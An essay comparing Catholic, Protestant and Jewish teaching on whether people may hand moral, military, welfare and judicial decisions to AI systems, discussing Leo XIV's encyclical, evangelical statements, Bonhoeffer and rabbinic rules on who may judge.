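In paragraph 105, Leo defines accountability to mean that people can find out who must account for a decision, justify it, monitor it, and where necessary challenge it and remedy the harm. In paragraph 71, he also wants powerful technology companies to accept independent checks and give people ways to seek recourse. Legislators could turn most of these requirements into law.

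On a simple reading, forbidding people to delegate a decision is consistent with holding them responsible for the results if they do. The law forbids drunk driving and also holds drunk drivers responsible for the harm they cause. Under paragraph 74 of *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctor who lets software settle a patient's treatment has done wrong in delegating, and under paragraph 46 she must answer for what follows.

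The main difficulty is that responsibility is also given as the reason for the ban. In paragraph 111 the departments quote the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine. But by their own account nobody can transfer it, because machines are not moral agents and the person who delegates stays responsible. If a doctor who delegates a decision remains responsible for it, the loss of responsibility cannot be what makes delegating wrong.

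Leo's definition also requires someone to justify the decision, which suggests a possible solution. A benefits director who never opens a file can justify Dobbs's hours only by saying that the formula is usually right. If that is enough, paragraph 105 allows delegation with a good appeals process. If the director has to give reasons specific to Dobbs, somebody must look at the case, though perhaps only after Dobbs complains. Leo XIV does not say which kind of justification he requires. His phrase "that judgment," in paragraph 103, seems to me to favor reasons about the individual, but it is a weak basis for a rule.

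### Lethal and "otherwise irreversible" decisions

Leo's firmest statement on delegation is in paragraph 198, in his chapter on war. He writes that moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognizing the other as a person, and therefore "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems."

Leo is replying to talk of "artificial moral agents" that would tell right from wrong more consistently than people do. The translations differ slightly. InfoVaticana's *The thematic dispersion of Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) describes a machine that could "guarantee" the distinction between good and evil, while the English text from the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales describes machines "able to distinguish" right from wrong. Leo sounds doubtful in both versions that machines can do this, but his argument does not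 depend on that doubt, because he holds that moral judgment is more than calculation, however consistent.

Autonomous weapons are the main example. The U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026) describes weapons that search for targets matching a programmed profile and could attack without a human operator. An army using such a drone to find military trucks, for example, could require a soldier to study each truck and approve the strike, give the soldier ten seconds to cancel a strike the drone has already chosen, or let the drone act alone after launch.

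Paragraph 200 rules out the last arrangement, because it requires lethal force to remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control." The ten-second veto probably fails too, because Leo's criteria in paragraph 199 include the time that moral judgment takes, and he denies that speed should be the supreme consideration. The officer who wrote the target profile exercised judgment about trucks in general, but not about the one carrying a family.

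Even the soldier's approval may be open to objection. Leo also says that any technology that makes it easier to attack without seeing human faces lowers the moral threshold of conflict. That objection applies to a drone operator looking at a gray blur and to most artillery.

An army might object that the rule is too strict because its drone mistakes civilians for soldiers less often than frightened young soldiers do. Even if that is true, part of Leo XIV's answer still applies. He thinks AI makes war quicker and more impersonal, so states resort to it more readily. If a drone makes half as many mistakes per strike but the army strikes three times as often, it kills more civilians by mistake. Neither Leo XIV nor the USCCB backgrounder offers evidence on whether armies would strike more often.

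It is uncertain whether "otherwise irreversible" applies beyond war, but the context suggests that it does not. The heading is "Weapons and artificial intelligence," the following sentence is about war, and in paragraph 199 Leo speaks of irreversible decisions made "in the context of war." The phrase would not be redundant if it covered only war, since an army can blow up a dam or blind a man without killing anyone.

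Leo is writing about war, but his reasoning is broader. His premise about conscience does not mention weapons, and if it forbids entrusting a missile strike to a machine, it is hard to see why it would permit entrusting a machine with other irreversible decisions about a person. The American bishops treat the paragraph as a rule about war, yet they too write that "judgments over life and death" must remain bound to living consciences.

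The broader reading would change little for executions. Since 2018, the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, has called the death penalty inadmissible, whoever orders it. One reason given in the revised text, which Feser (2023) reproduces, is that modern prisons can protect the public without definitively depriving the guilty of the chance of redemption. A Catholic who accepts this teaching needs no separate rule against death sentences imposed by machines. The broader reading would matter more if a state used software to rank petitions for clemency and nobody read the lowest-ranked ones.

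Paragraph 74 of *Antiqua et Nova* already covers withdrawing life support, so the encyclical would add only its greater authority. The reading matters most for decisions that are neither military nor medical, such as deporting a man to a country where his enemies are waiting, or permanently ending a mother's legal rights over her child. Without it, neither document clearly bans delegating those decisions.

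Taken literally, however, "irreversible" describes almost every decision. Nobody can give back a month in jail, or the months that Dobbs spent without enough help. A ban that wide would also cover the job and benefit decisions in paragraph 102, and it would be strange for a pope to announce it in passing in a discussion of weapons. The safest interpretation is that Leo has forbidden entrusting irreversible decisions to machines in war. His reason can be extended to other cases where no later ruling or payment could make up the loss, but Catholics would have to argue for each extension.

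### Giving machines good values

Later in paragraph 198, Leo writes that it remains important to instill "values and sound judgment" in AI systems as far as possible, and to let models establish appropriate boundaries. Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish report in *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical* that he presented the encyclical at the Vatican alongside Christopher Olah, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic.

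Leo wants these values to help people listen to their own consciences. A drone that refused to fire on a hospital might do that, and the remark about boundaries suggests that he would approve, even though the drone would be acting without a human decision. His ban therefore applies to a machine that kills on its own but not to one that refuses to kill. This is reasonable where a person can still order the strike later, since nobody can undo a strike.

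"Sound judgment" is an odd phrase from someone who denies, in paragraph 99, that these systems judge good and evil. He presumably means that their outputs should resemble those of a person who judges well. If so, he thinks good outputs are worth having even from a system without a conscience, which is close to what a defender of automated decisions would say.

In paragraph 107 Leo XIV discusses alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. He calls it insufficient unless people can openly debate the ethical frameworks involved, because otherwise those who control AI will impose their moral vision on everyone else. A parliament could partly meet this objection by debating and publishing the values built into its benefits software. The objection in paragraph 198 would still apply, because the software would still lack a conscience.

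### Critics and replies

Reviewers disagreed about how severe the encyclical was. According to Cusack (2026), in *Reactions to Magnifica Humanitas reveal anxieties of the AI age*, The New York Times found it "disappointingly mild", while Forbes read it in nearly apocalyptic terms. The encyclical's severity varies by passage, from a worry about automated decisions in paragraph 102 to a ban in paragraph 198.

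Several critics complain of vagueness or lack of focus. First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?* calls the nearly 43,000-word text "sprawling." Engels, in *Magnifica Humanitas*, subtitled "The Encyclical That Almost Said No," thinks the Church backed away from the question that matters most. The complaint is fair on delegation, because a welfare official who read both documents would learn that she must be careful and accountable, but not whether she may let a program settle a claim.

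Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the encyclical reads like an AI ethics paper from 2022. The encyclical does not discuss artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across all intellectual tasks, although the Vatican had discussed it in 2025. This omission matters less for delegation, because neither Leo's text nor *Antiqua et Nova* makes the rule depend on how capable the machine is. Leo writes in paragraph 233 that no computational system, "however sophisticated," can create a conscience that discerns good from evil. According to a footnote in *Antiqua et Nova*, even a general AI that seemed truly intelligent would still be only "functional."

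Defenders reply that the critics wanted a different kind of document. The legal scholar Paolo Carozza told the National Catholic Register, in *‘A Hopeful Document’*, that the encyclical is concerned with whether AI makes communities more humane, just and participatory, not whether AI itself is good or bad. That answers people who wanted a condemnation, but it does not help the welfare official. The Catholic Herald's *Tech leaders should take Pope Leo XIV’s AI encyclical seriously* reports that a Catholic technology executive has urged companies to treat the encyclical as a practical guide, and paragraph 105 at least could serve as one. Bill Gates and a congressman from Silicon Valley have also endorsed it (McLellan, 2026, *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*), but endorsements from people close to the technology industry are poor evidence against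 the charge that it is too mild.

The charge of excessive strictness applies most strongly to the word "never" in paragraph 74. Two paragraphs earlier, the Vatican departments hope that AI will bring good care to isolated people. Some of those people have no doctor within reach, and for them the alternative to a machine's decision may be no treatment. At the encyclical's launch, the theologian Rowlands (2026) rightly stressed that the popes' letters are positive as well as cautious about technology, but this does not make paragraph 74 less strict.

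Other critics think the texts are wrong about AI itself. Leo's account of AI consists largely of what it lacks. Just Tech's *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI* reports that Yuval Levin, an American political writer, finds this account too narrow and dismissive. The criticism applies more strongly to Francis. He told the G7 that generative AI develops no new analyses or concepts and only rearranges what it finds, which is not true of current systems.

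Leo XIV is more careful, but his position has a problem too. In paragraph 98 he accepts that AI systems are "cultivated" more than built, and that their internal representations remain unknown even to their makers. In paragraph 99 he states flatly that these systems do not understand what they produce. He cannot know this from looking inside them, so he bases it on their lack of a body, experience and relationships through which to grow in wisdom. He therefore needs an argument that understanding requires these things.

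UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) says that Catholic philosophy has such an argument, about how the human intellect grasps the essence of things instead of piecing data together, but criticizes Leo for treating it too briefly and hazily. The 2025 note says more about it. The Vatican departments follow Aquinas in distinguishing *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, from *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgment, and they confine AI to a "logical-mathematical framework." But they infer what AI can never grasp from a description of how it works, and neither the note nor the encyclical does much to justify that inference to someone who thinks understanding could arise from calculation.

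## Personal accountability before God in Protestant ethics

The Protestant case against handing moral decisions to machines starts from the belief that every person must answer to God for his or her own actions. Paul states this belief in Romans 14:12, a verse Baptists have long relied on. The Southern Baptist Convention's *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026) cites the verse in support of religious liberty, because someone who must answer to God individually has to be free to respond to God without state coercion. On this view, people cannot transfer their accountability to whoever gave the order or wrote the software.

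Paul was writing to Christians in Rome who were quarreling over meat and holy days. He told them to stop judging one another because God would judge each of them, and he wanted each to be convinced in his own mind. The verse is therefore about a person's own conduct, not about who should make decisions about other people. An official who lets a formula set a disabled woman's care hours will answer to God for that choice, just as a nurse would for setting the hours herself. To derive a non-delegation principle from Romans, a Protestant has to show that letting the formula decide is itself wrong.

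Martin Luther gave this accountability its classic form in 1521, when he refused before the emperor at Worms to retract his books unless someone could refute him from scripture or plain reason. He said that his conscience was captive to the word of God and that popes and councils had often erred. Catholic theology treats conscience as a judgment about an act, which prudence helps a person to carry through. Luther was less concerned with how a person reasons toward a decision than with scripture's support for it and the person's duty to answer to God for it. Protestant writers on AI therefore spend little time on whether a machine could perform acts of prudence such as counsel or command, since for them it is enough that a machine will never answer to God.

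The belief that each person is accountable to God also leaves Protestants without a magisterium. In 2023, Southern Baptists adopted their first resolution on AI and, at the same meeting, one titled "On Christ's Sole Lordship Over Every Human Conscience" (The Baptist Paper, *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI*, 2023). The council of the EKD, the main Protestant church body in Germany, wrote its memorandum on peace, *Welt in Unordnung* (2025), to help people form their own consciences, and says it has no ready answers. Fischer (2026) objects that the council still claims to speak for Protestant ethics, when it should be helping people work out such questions for themselves. A church that hesitates to settle moral questions for its members has some reason to be wary of letting software settle them.

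Some Protestants do talk about virtues. In *Task force to consider church AI policy*, Frankling (2026) reports that Anglicans in Canada have taken the first step toward a task force meant to find "guiding virtues" for using generative AI. Anselm (2026), who helped lead the drafting of the German memorandum, argues for an "ethics of prudence" that weighs competing interests.

### What the evangelical statement affirms and denies

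The Southern Baptists' Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) has reprinted all twelve articles of the 2019 evangelical statement in a guide for churches, *The Work of Our Hands*. In Article 3, the signatories deny that humans "can or should cede" their moral accountability to any AI that will ever exist. If nobody can cede accountability, then losing it cannot be what makes delegation wrong, which is the same difficulty the Vatican texts face. The "should" makes most sense as a ban on acting as if the machine will be accountable instead.

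The signatories add that God will judge people for their own actions and for those of the tools they create, which makes programmers accountable as well as users. They also write that humans alone bear "the responsibility for moral decision making." This is the closest Article 3 comes to a principle against delegation, though a person can be responsible for a decision without having made it, as government ministers are for decisions made in their departments.

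This argument does not depend on machines performing badly. The signatories grant that AI often exceeds human ability at processing data and making determinations, and in Article 12 they expect it to far surpass many human abilities.

In their article on medicine, they mostly welcome AI-related advances, calling them an expression of "common grace," the kindness that God shows to believers and unbelievers alike. They ask that the usual principles of medical ethics guide these advances, and they reject utilitarian ways of distributing care that override human dignity. Unlike the Vatican's departments in *Antiqua et Nova*, they do not reserve the choice of treatment for a doctor.

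On war, the signatories require "human oversight or review" of any lethal action that AI conducts or substantially enables. Review alone would satisfy this, so an officer could comply by reading the drone's log the next morning, even if no human decided on the strike. The signatories deny that anyone can delegate human agency or moral culpability in war, and they hold people fully responsible for whatever the system does. But unlike Leo XIV, they seem to accept that the system itself may take the lethal action.

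Their strictest wording on delegation is in Article 11, on public policy, where they say that AI, however advanced, should never receive the governing authority that God has granted "to human beings alone." They cite Romans 13, where Paul calls the ruler God's servant. Their objection is that AI has no standing to govern, so it would hold even if a person answered for every decision. It would apply to what Arkansas did only if setting Tammy Dobbs's care hours counts as governing rather than administration. The signatories do not say how to distinguish the two.

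### Southern Baptists since 2019

The 2023 resolution repeats that humans alone bear moral responsibility for developing and using AI, and asks leaders in government and industry to use it with "the utmost care and discernment." It sets no rule for who must make which decisions. *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (Baptist Message, 2026) reports that delegates adopted 11 resolutions in June 2026. None of the 11 proposals drafted for that meeting was about AI, but one about the physically gathered church affirmed that digital tools cannot replace the personal ministry of pastors and members.

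Southern Baptists have been much firmer about their own work. Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) holds ministers "responsible before God and others" for how they use AI. It says that nobody can automate or outsource disciple-making, and that AI should never replace counseling or mentoring.

One case in the ERLC guide is about a pastor who lightly edits sermons drafted by AI. A colleague sees nothing wrong with this, because the pastor is still the one preaching. The ERLC's researchers disagree and call it generally unwise and unethical to let AI replace the hard work of preparation. The pastor is still accountable, since he preaches to people who know him and answers for every word. But the researchers think he misses the way studying the text would have changed him, and that his congregation suffers as a result. This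 objection is the closest Southern Baptists come to an outright ban on delegation, and it rests mainly on the pastor's formation and little on his accountability before God.

### Lutheran, Reformed and Anglican statements

The Evangelical Lutheran Church in America has a broader rule. In a paper applying its existing social teaching to AI, the ELCA (2026) calls for every application to include "human beings in the loop who remain accountable for its use," and for corporations to be liable for egregious harm. It bases this on a principle of participation, under which people affected by a technology should have a say in it, and not on the Last Judgment. The quoted phrase doesn't require a person to judge each case, since a supervisor who oversees ten thousand automated decisions a day is in the loop and accountable even if they have judged none of them.

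The Lutheran drafters expect AI agents to "assume greater and new responsibility for things humans do." The evangelical signatories would object, since they deny that technology can have any responsibility. The Lutherans probably mean only that agents will do more of the work. They also ask their church to respect the consciences of both members who think people should avoid AI altogether and members who want as much of it as possible.

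Other churches have written more about the purposes of AI than about final decisions. The regional church of Kurhessen-Waldeck in Germany, the EKKW, adopted the principle "human before machine," meaning that human welfare is the starting point and goal of its use of AI. A formula that allocated care fairly might satisfy that principle. A leaflet backed by the Schweizerische Evangelische Allianz (2026), the Swiss evangelical alliance, comes closer to the argument from Romans. It calls on churches to use AI "in responsibility before God" and places responsibility for content with human beings, but it deals with preaching and pastoral care.

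The Lutheran World Federation and the World Communion of Reformed Churches helped to sponsor a consultation in South Korea in August 2025. The title of the World Council of Churches' *Faith communities issue urgent call to transform AI from profit to life* suggests that the consultation's main theme was economic. The Church of England's *Synod affirms work key human dignity and purpose face AI revolution* (2024) reports that the General Synod approved a motion on the dignity of purposeful work in February 2024, which was also mainly about economics. Neither the consultation nor the motion settles whether a judge, for example, may leave a sentence to a program.

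### Bonhoeffer on guilt

Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German Lutheran pastor, joined the conspiracy against Hitler, and the Nazis hanged him in April 1945. In an Austrian Protestant text, Swoboda recalls Bonhoeffer's view that when the state does wrong, people may have to obstruct it, and that doing so can make them guilty.

Bonhoeffer set out his account of responsible action in the unfinished manuscripts published after the war as *Ethics*. A responsible person acts on behalf of others and looks at the situation as it is, instead of looking for a principle to apply. She decides without a rule to justify the decision, and accepts the guilt if it wrongs someone. Bonhoeffer took his example from Kant, who held that you may not lie even to a murderer who asks whether your friend is hiding in your house. Bonhoeffer thought you should lie, because refusing would keep your conscience clean at your friend's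 expense, but that you should also admit the lie makes you guilty. Someone who acts this way does not claim to be justified before God, and can only hope for mercy.

The German council reasons similarly about nuclear weapons. In its view, ethics requires giving them up, but doing so might put a state in grave danger, and those responsible incur guilt whichever they choose.

Bonhoeffer wrote nothing about algorithms, so a theologian has to extend his account to cover them, most naturally by considering blame. If a parolee robs someone, people will hold the parole officer responsible if she overruled his risk score, but they will blame the score if she followed it. Relying on the score gives her a way to decide about people without ever being guilty of anything, which is the kind of innocence Bonhoeffer distrusted. The program cannot take on the guilt in her place, because it has no standing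 before God.

That seems right about the temptation, but it is a weak argument against delegation. Bonhoeffer was describing extreme cases, and he insisted that nobody may turn the exception into a norm. Most benefit awards are not extreme. His account, like Aquinas's account of equity, supports having someone who can break the rule when a case demands it, but it gives no reason to stop delegating routine cases.

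Bonhoeffer's account of guilt can also support using an algorithm. A welfare director might believe that a formula will wrong fewer people than her exhausted caseworkers do. She adopts it knowing that it will still wrong some people, and she accepts the guilt for that. No rule settled the decision for her, and she doesn't pretend to be innocent. One could reply that Bonhoeffer's liar takes on guilt for a particular friend, while the director takes it on in advance for people she will never meet, which demands very little of her. But a government that keeps nuclear weapons also takes on guilt in advance for strangers, on a far larger scale, and the German council considers that guilt real.

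### The autopilot objection

An airline captain who switches on the autopilot is still responsible for the flight. The autopilot makes many small corrections that she never considers, and nobody thinks she has failed her passengers or God. It therefore seems that a person can let a tool make decisions and remain accountable for them. If so, under the Protestant argument officials may not blame the machine, but they may still use it.

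Southern Baptists have come close to conceding this. When the evangelical statement came out, the ERLC explained that programmers would have to settle in advance whether a self-driving car should always minimize deaths or put its passengers first. It said that human beings must decide such questions and that Christians should take the lead. But people would decide them once, as general rules, and the car would apply the rules in each crash. The ERLC also classed such cars as "artificial moral agents," although Article 3 of the statement denies that technology can be a moral agent.

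One reply is that the captain is present and can take over. This is true in a cockpit, but not in a car with nobody at the wheel. A state could also meet this standard just by paying someone to watch the formula run. Whether people in that position actually step in is a factual question.

Another reply is that the autopilot does not decide anything. Kunkel (2021), in *Autoregulative Waffensysteme*, prefers to call the functions of so-called autonomous weapons "autoregulative", which makes the weapons more like a thermostat than a soldier. Used as a reply, this distinction excuses too much. The Arkansas formula also only regulated itself within limits that people had set, so by the same reasoning nobody in Arkansas broke the rule that humans must decide.

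A more promising argument is that an autopilot steers a plane and does not judge the passengers. The captain owes them a safe arrival, by any safe means. If Dobbs was owed only the right number of hours, any method that produced that number would be acceptable too. Protestants who think she was owed more usually appeal to love of neighbor, and the ELCA paper refers to discerning the needs of neighbors "as we encounter them." That is a good reason for someone to meet Dobbs before deciding, but it is the objection from attention, which would apply even if nobody had to give God an account.

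Article 11 offers a different way to distinguish an autopilot from a parole board, since only the board has authority over people. This distinction does not depend on how well the machine judges. However, it covers only governments, so a private insurer could ignore it. Paul also wrote Romans 13 to tell Christians to obey their rulers, not to say what sort of being may rule.

"The program told me to" is no better an answer to God than "I was following orders." But a parole officer who had spent years comparing the program's record with her own would have a real answer, and it is hard to see why a Protestant should reject it. Romans 14:12 gives her a strong reason to check the program before she delegates to it and to take responsibility for the results, but a much weaker reason to judge every case herself.

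### Disagreement over weapons

Protestants disagree most openly about machines that kill. Jerry Pillay leads the World Council of Churches, a fellowship of Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches. In the *WCC general secretary address at the Religions for Peace 2026 International Council* (2026), he said that autonomous systems should never have ultimate authority over life and death. He said people must be able to interrupt the system at any stage, understand what it can do, and answer for what it does, since a machine "cannot suffer punishment or reflect on [its] wrongdoing." Pillay also condemns delegating any decision that "could lead to death or injury." Taken literally, this would rule out autopilots, so he presumably means decisions to harm someone.

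In June 2026 his organization went further and signed a call to halt the use of AI in military "kill chains," including systems that only support a human decision, according to the World Council of Churches' *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* (2026). A non-delegation principle alone cannot justify halting these support systems, because a soldier who considers a program's advice and then judges the target has not delegated that judgment. The churches would also need to claim, for instance, that soldiers under fire accept the advice without judging the target themselves. The evangelical signatories are more open to military AI, which they think may spare noncombatants.

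Engelhardt has gone furthest in defending the weapons. According to the foreword to his doctoral thesis, he assumes that a fallen world needs armies and that armies must use their weapons responsibly, which includes killing as few civilians as possible. A machine does not fly into a killing frenzy and shoot bystanders. In a later article, Engelhardt (2024) treats whether machines may decide over life and death as the central question of the debate.

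His argument is awkward for other Protestants because it starts from their own doctrine of sin. If people are as fallen as the Reformers taught, a frightened or vengeful soldier is a poor safeguard. Other Protestants usually answer that the people who build and buy the weapons are fallen too. The Lutheran drafters warn against misplaced trust in human knowledge. The evangelical signatories expect every AI system to carry its makers' biases, though in the same article they recommend AI for finding and removing biases in human decisions.

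## Who may judge in Jewish law

Jewish law has detailed rules about who may be a judge, covering age, parentage and whether the person has children, as well as learning and character. The rabbis wrote many of them for courts that have not sat since antiquity. The rules offer much more support for the objection from standing than Romans 13 does. But some of them are about how well a person would judge, and a machine might one day satisfy those.

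### The seven qualities

Maimonides, the twelfth-century jurist and philosopher, collected the rules on who may judge in his *Laws of the Sanhedrin*. The ordinary court for disputes over money has three judges, and he requires each to have seven qualities: wisdom, humility, fear of God, a loathing for money, a love of truth, the affection of other people and a good name.

A machine could acquire several of these qualities. Examiners can test its wisdom, and years of sound decisions might earn it a good name. Maimonides thinks judges win affection by being humble, good company and gentle in speech, and many people already find chatbots good company. The requirement that judges loathe money applies oddly to a program. It has no money to worry about, so nobody can bribe it, but somebody could bribe the company that maintains it.

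Fear of God and love of truth are harder for an algorithm to satisfy. Maimonides wants judges who pursue justice from their own inclination and have overcome their evil impulses. A system with no inclinations of its own cannot meet this standard, even if it never favors a wrongdoer.

Sefaria's *Desirable Qualities in a Judge*, a set of sources from an online library of Jewish texts, includes a rabbinic teaching that a judge with only four of these seven qualities may serve if nobody has them all. A defender of machine judges could argue that a machine has four, without counting any that involve God. But the rabbis were allowing for a shortage of good men, and they assumed that the candidates would be human beings who have to obey the law they apply.

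Other rules exclude people for reasons unrelated to how well they judge. Maimonides disqualifies a court of three if one member is a convert, unless the convert's mother was born Jewish. Traditional law also bars women from judging. These rules show that standing to judge is separate from ability, but they complicate an objection to machines based on standing. Several of the Conservative rabbis who approved Nevins's opinion on AI were women, so their movement has already decided that one traditional exclusion was wrong. It therefore needs a better reason to exclude machines than their absence from the tradition.

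Maimonides also places a duty on whoever appoints the judges. In Sefaria's *Sefer HaMitzvot, Negative Commandments.284*, he forbids an official to appoint a judge who is not an expert because he is handsome or powerful or "knows all the languages." A ministry that chose a chatbot as a judge because it wrote fluently would itself be breaking this rule.

### Mercy, dissent and the judge's own eyes

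Capital cases went to a Sanhedrin, a court of at least 23 judges. In the *Babylonian Talmud*, the main record of rabbinic debate from late antiquity, the rabbis bar very old men, eunuchs and childless men from this court. Rabbi Judah also bars cruel men. Maimonides explains that judges should be merciful. A childless man could still try lesser cases, according to an early rabbinic text that Danby (1919) translates in *Tractate Sanhedrin*.

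If the rule against childless judges is about parenthood itself, a machine cannot satisfy it. But the rabbis seem to have treated having children as evidence of tenderness. That makes the rule a little like a risk score, since it excludes a kind man because of what childless men are supposedly like. If the rabbis wanted a tendency toward merciful verdicts, engineers could build that into a machine. Rabbi Judah also bars men biased toward leniency, however, which suggests that a judge can be too merciful. And the rule reverses for a defendant who has enticed others to idolatry, because the Torah forbids the court to spare him.

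The rabbis had already written leniency into court procedure. A majority of one was enough to acquit, but a conviction required a majority of two, Israel National News notes in *The Sanhedrin & Unanimous Conviction*. The rabbis still cared who the judges were, so they apparently thought that merciful rules could not replace merciful judges.

In Jewish law, a defendant goes free if all the judges vote to convict. The Talmud's explanation, translated in Sefaria's *Unanimous Juries in Louisiana*, is that a court must wait overnight before convicting, in case a judge thinks of a ground for acquittal. If all the judges are already convinced, none of them will look for one. The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham gives another common explanation in *If They All Convicted Him — He Is Acquitted*. Almost every case has something to be said for the defendant, so if 23 judges all miss it, they are probably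 biased.

Twenty-three copies of one program would normally cast the same vote, so under this rule their unanimous guilty votes could never convict anyone. Different programs trained on the same texts might do little better. This is a practical problem, which a court could address by mixing systems or having one of them search all night for grounds to acquit. The worry about bias also applies to algorithms that only advise judges. If every judge in a state sees the same risk score, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, even though each of them has judged the case. It would be unwise to rely heavily on this rule, however, because Feldman, in *The Many Lessons of Justice Scalia's Favorite Gemara*, finds its plain meaning so shocking that it calls for reinterpretation.

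The rabbis first offered the maxim that a judge has only what his eyes see to comfort judges, though it sounds like a demand for personal judgment. In the passage quoted in Sefaria's *NLP And Psak*, a collection of sources on machine learning and religious rulings, a judge wonders why he should take on such a painful job when God will hold him to account for his mistakes. The answer is that he has to do his best with what is in front of him and is not accountable for anything else.

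Rava, a fourth-century rabbi, used the maxim differently. He told two younger colleagues that if they found a flaw in one of his rulings, they should come and ask him about it, and he would explain it or take it back. After his death they should not tear up such a ruling, because he might have had an answer, but they should not follow it either, since a judge has only what his own eyes see. A judge who copies a program's output without understanding it does what Rava told his colleagues not to do. But a program that can give its reasons, and withdraw them when they fail, is more like the living Rava, whom his colleagues could question. The maxim is therefore a strong argument against relying blindly on machines but a fairly weak one against using them at all. Deciding whether a program "sees" a case in the required sense requires first settling whether it understands anything.

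### Judgments and rulings

A dayan's judgment binds the people before the court. A posek is a rabbi who rules on questions of halakha, such as whether a chicken is kosher, and people usually choose whom to ask. A posek's ruling still has some force, because the Talmud bars one rabbi from permitting what another has already forbidden.

Jewish Vues' *Is an AI Posek Kosher?* argues that a new ruling must come from someone inside the covenant who is bound by the commandments, because ruling is a religious act. A ruling on a chicken, for example, gives it a status it did not have before. Women and even children can qualify if they know enough, but no machine ever could, and neither could a learned gentile. A machine may look up what an existing book says about a case, because that is only reference. The article acknowledges that it can cite no text saying a gentile may not rule, so its argument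 rests on a theory of what rulings are.

Rabbis have argued before about rulings taken straight from a book. Samuel Edels (born 1555) said that people who ruled from the standard code without knowing its reasons were destroying the world. A later commentator, also quoted in the Sefaria collection, thought this might no longer apply because newer commentaries printed the reasons next to the laws. If that is right, some of the opposition to machines could fade as they get better at producing the reasons for their rulings.

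### Ariel, Cherlow and Abraham

Yaakov Ariel, a senior Israeli Orthodox rabbi, rejects rulings by AI altogether. He says that halakha comes "only by human thought" and that a computer's reasoning is not human, however sophisticated it becomes. He allows people to read what a computer produces but not to rely on it. He cites Menashe Klein, who wrote a large collection of responsa and preferred a Torah scroll checked by a person who made a mistake to one that a computer had checked without error.

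Abraham quotes these remarks in *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings* and asks what Ariel means. If Ariel fears that the machine will be wrong, rabbis can test it, for instance with their ordination exams. If he means that it lacks authority, Abraham answers that no rabbi today has formal authority either. The Sanhedrin did, so people had to obey it whether or not it was right. People consult present-day rabbis only as experts who are likely to be correct, and a machine could become an expert too. Abraham would accept a ruling from a gentile who knew the law and could be trusted to state it honestly. He considers Klein's preference absurd, since Klein himself supposes that the computer got it right.

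One reader defended Ariel by saying that halakha is not an exact science. On this view, an argument is sound when it seems sound to human beings, so when a computer and a person disagree about one, the person is right by definition. This is the best version of Ariel's claim because no exam could refute it, and it fits the principle, best known from the story of the oven of Akhnai, that the law "is not in heaven." Abraham answered a similar argument in *Halakhic Ruling by AI* by saying that the machine "rules what a human being would have ruled." That answer works as long as the machine is imitating people, but it would not cover a machine that reasoned better than they do and reached conclusions they could not follow.

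In January 2024, another reader argued that someone who knows no halakha and hears that authorities disagree about a biblical prohibition must follow the strict view. He may be lenient only if he takes one rabbi as his own and adopts that rabbi's opinion. The rabbi must hold the opinion himself and be willing to live by it, and a program doesn't live by any opinion. Abraham replied that this argument assumes its conclusion, and that a well-trained program would usually be passing on the view of some lenient human authority anyway. I think the reader has a point, since relying on a rabbi does seem to involve more than estimating his accuracy, but Abraham's second reply makes the point matter much less in practice.

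The same reader could not quite follow Klein's argument that a human checker's verdict makes a scroll fit for use until somebody finds an error, whereas a computer's verdict has no such force. If a computer never missed anything, there would be no doubt left for a human verdict to resolve. This objection seems right, because whether a letter is missing from a scroll is a question of fact, which makes it a very poor example for the view that only people may decide. Klein would have had a stronger case with errors of judgment. In the Talmud, a court reverses a judge who overlooked a settled law, but if he merely weighed the arguments badly, it lets his honest mistake stand rather than reopen the case.

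Yuval Cherlow, an Israeli rabbi who writes on ethics for the rabbinical organization Tzohar, assumes a system that makes no mistakes and still has three reservations, which Abraham reports from a lecture. The first is that halakha recognizes only certain people as judges or decisors. Abraham replies that this matters only where a body has formal authority. He adds that even a town's official rabbi holds his position by the consent of the community, which "could also appoint a shepherd of cattle."

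Cherlow also says that a rabbi must fit the ruling to the person. When Moshe Feinstein, a leading twentieth-century authority, allowed a guide dog into a synagogue, Cherlow believes that Feinstein first saw that a blind man needed it and then looked for the legal grounds. Abraham isn't sure that machines could never do this, but he mainly objects to rabbis doing it. He thinks a posek should explain the permissible options and the drawbacks of each, and leave the choice to the questioner. This is attractive if the questioner is educated and confident, but less useful to someone who came to the rabbi because he could not choose. It does not apply in court, where the parties cannot choose the verdict.

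Cherlow's last reservation is that people who ask a rabbi a question are also looking for a relationship. In Tzohar's *Artificial Intelligence can Imitate Rabbinic Rulings*, he concedes that AI may come to produce responsa that nobody can tell from a great rabbi's, and may even learn how emotions work without having any. But he cites Exodus, where Moses tells his father-in-law that the people come to him "to seek God." Cherlow thinks that a reply from a person brings two souls into contact, and that knowing a person wrote it matters even if the words are the same. Abraham answers that people who want this contact should go to a rabbi, but that their wish is no reason to forbid others to ask a machine. Cherlow may not entirely disagree, since he writes that he partly hopes and partly expects that the God-fearing will not turn to AI, which falls short of prohibiting it.

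Other rabbis add practical and theological reasons. In *AI Paskening Halacha*, Raskin points out that rabbis were already reluctant to answer some questions by phone or text because they need to know who is asking. He adds that students learn much of the work by watching their teachers. He also believes that God helps a pious rabbi rule correctly. But if, as Jewish Vues observes, that help is for the questioner's benefit, it is not obvious why God would withhold it from someone who asked a machine.

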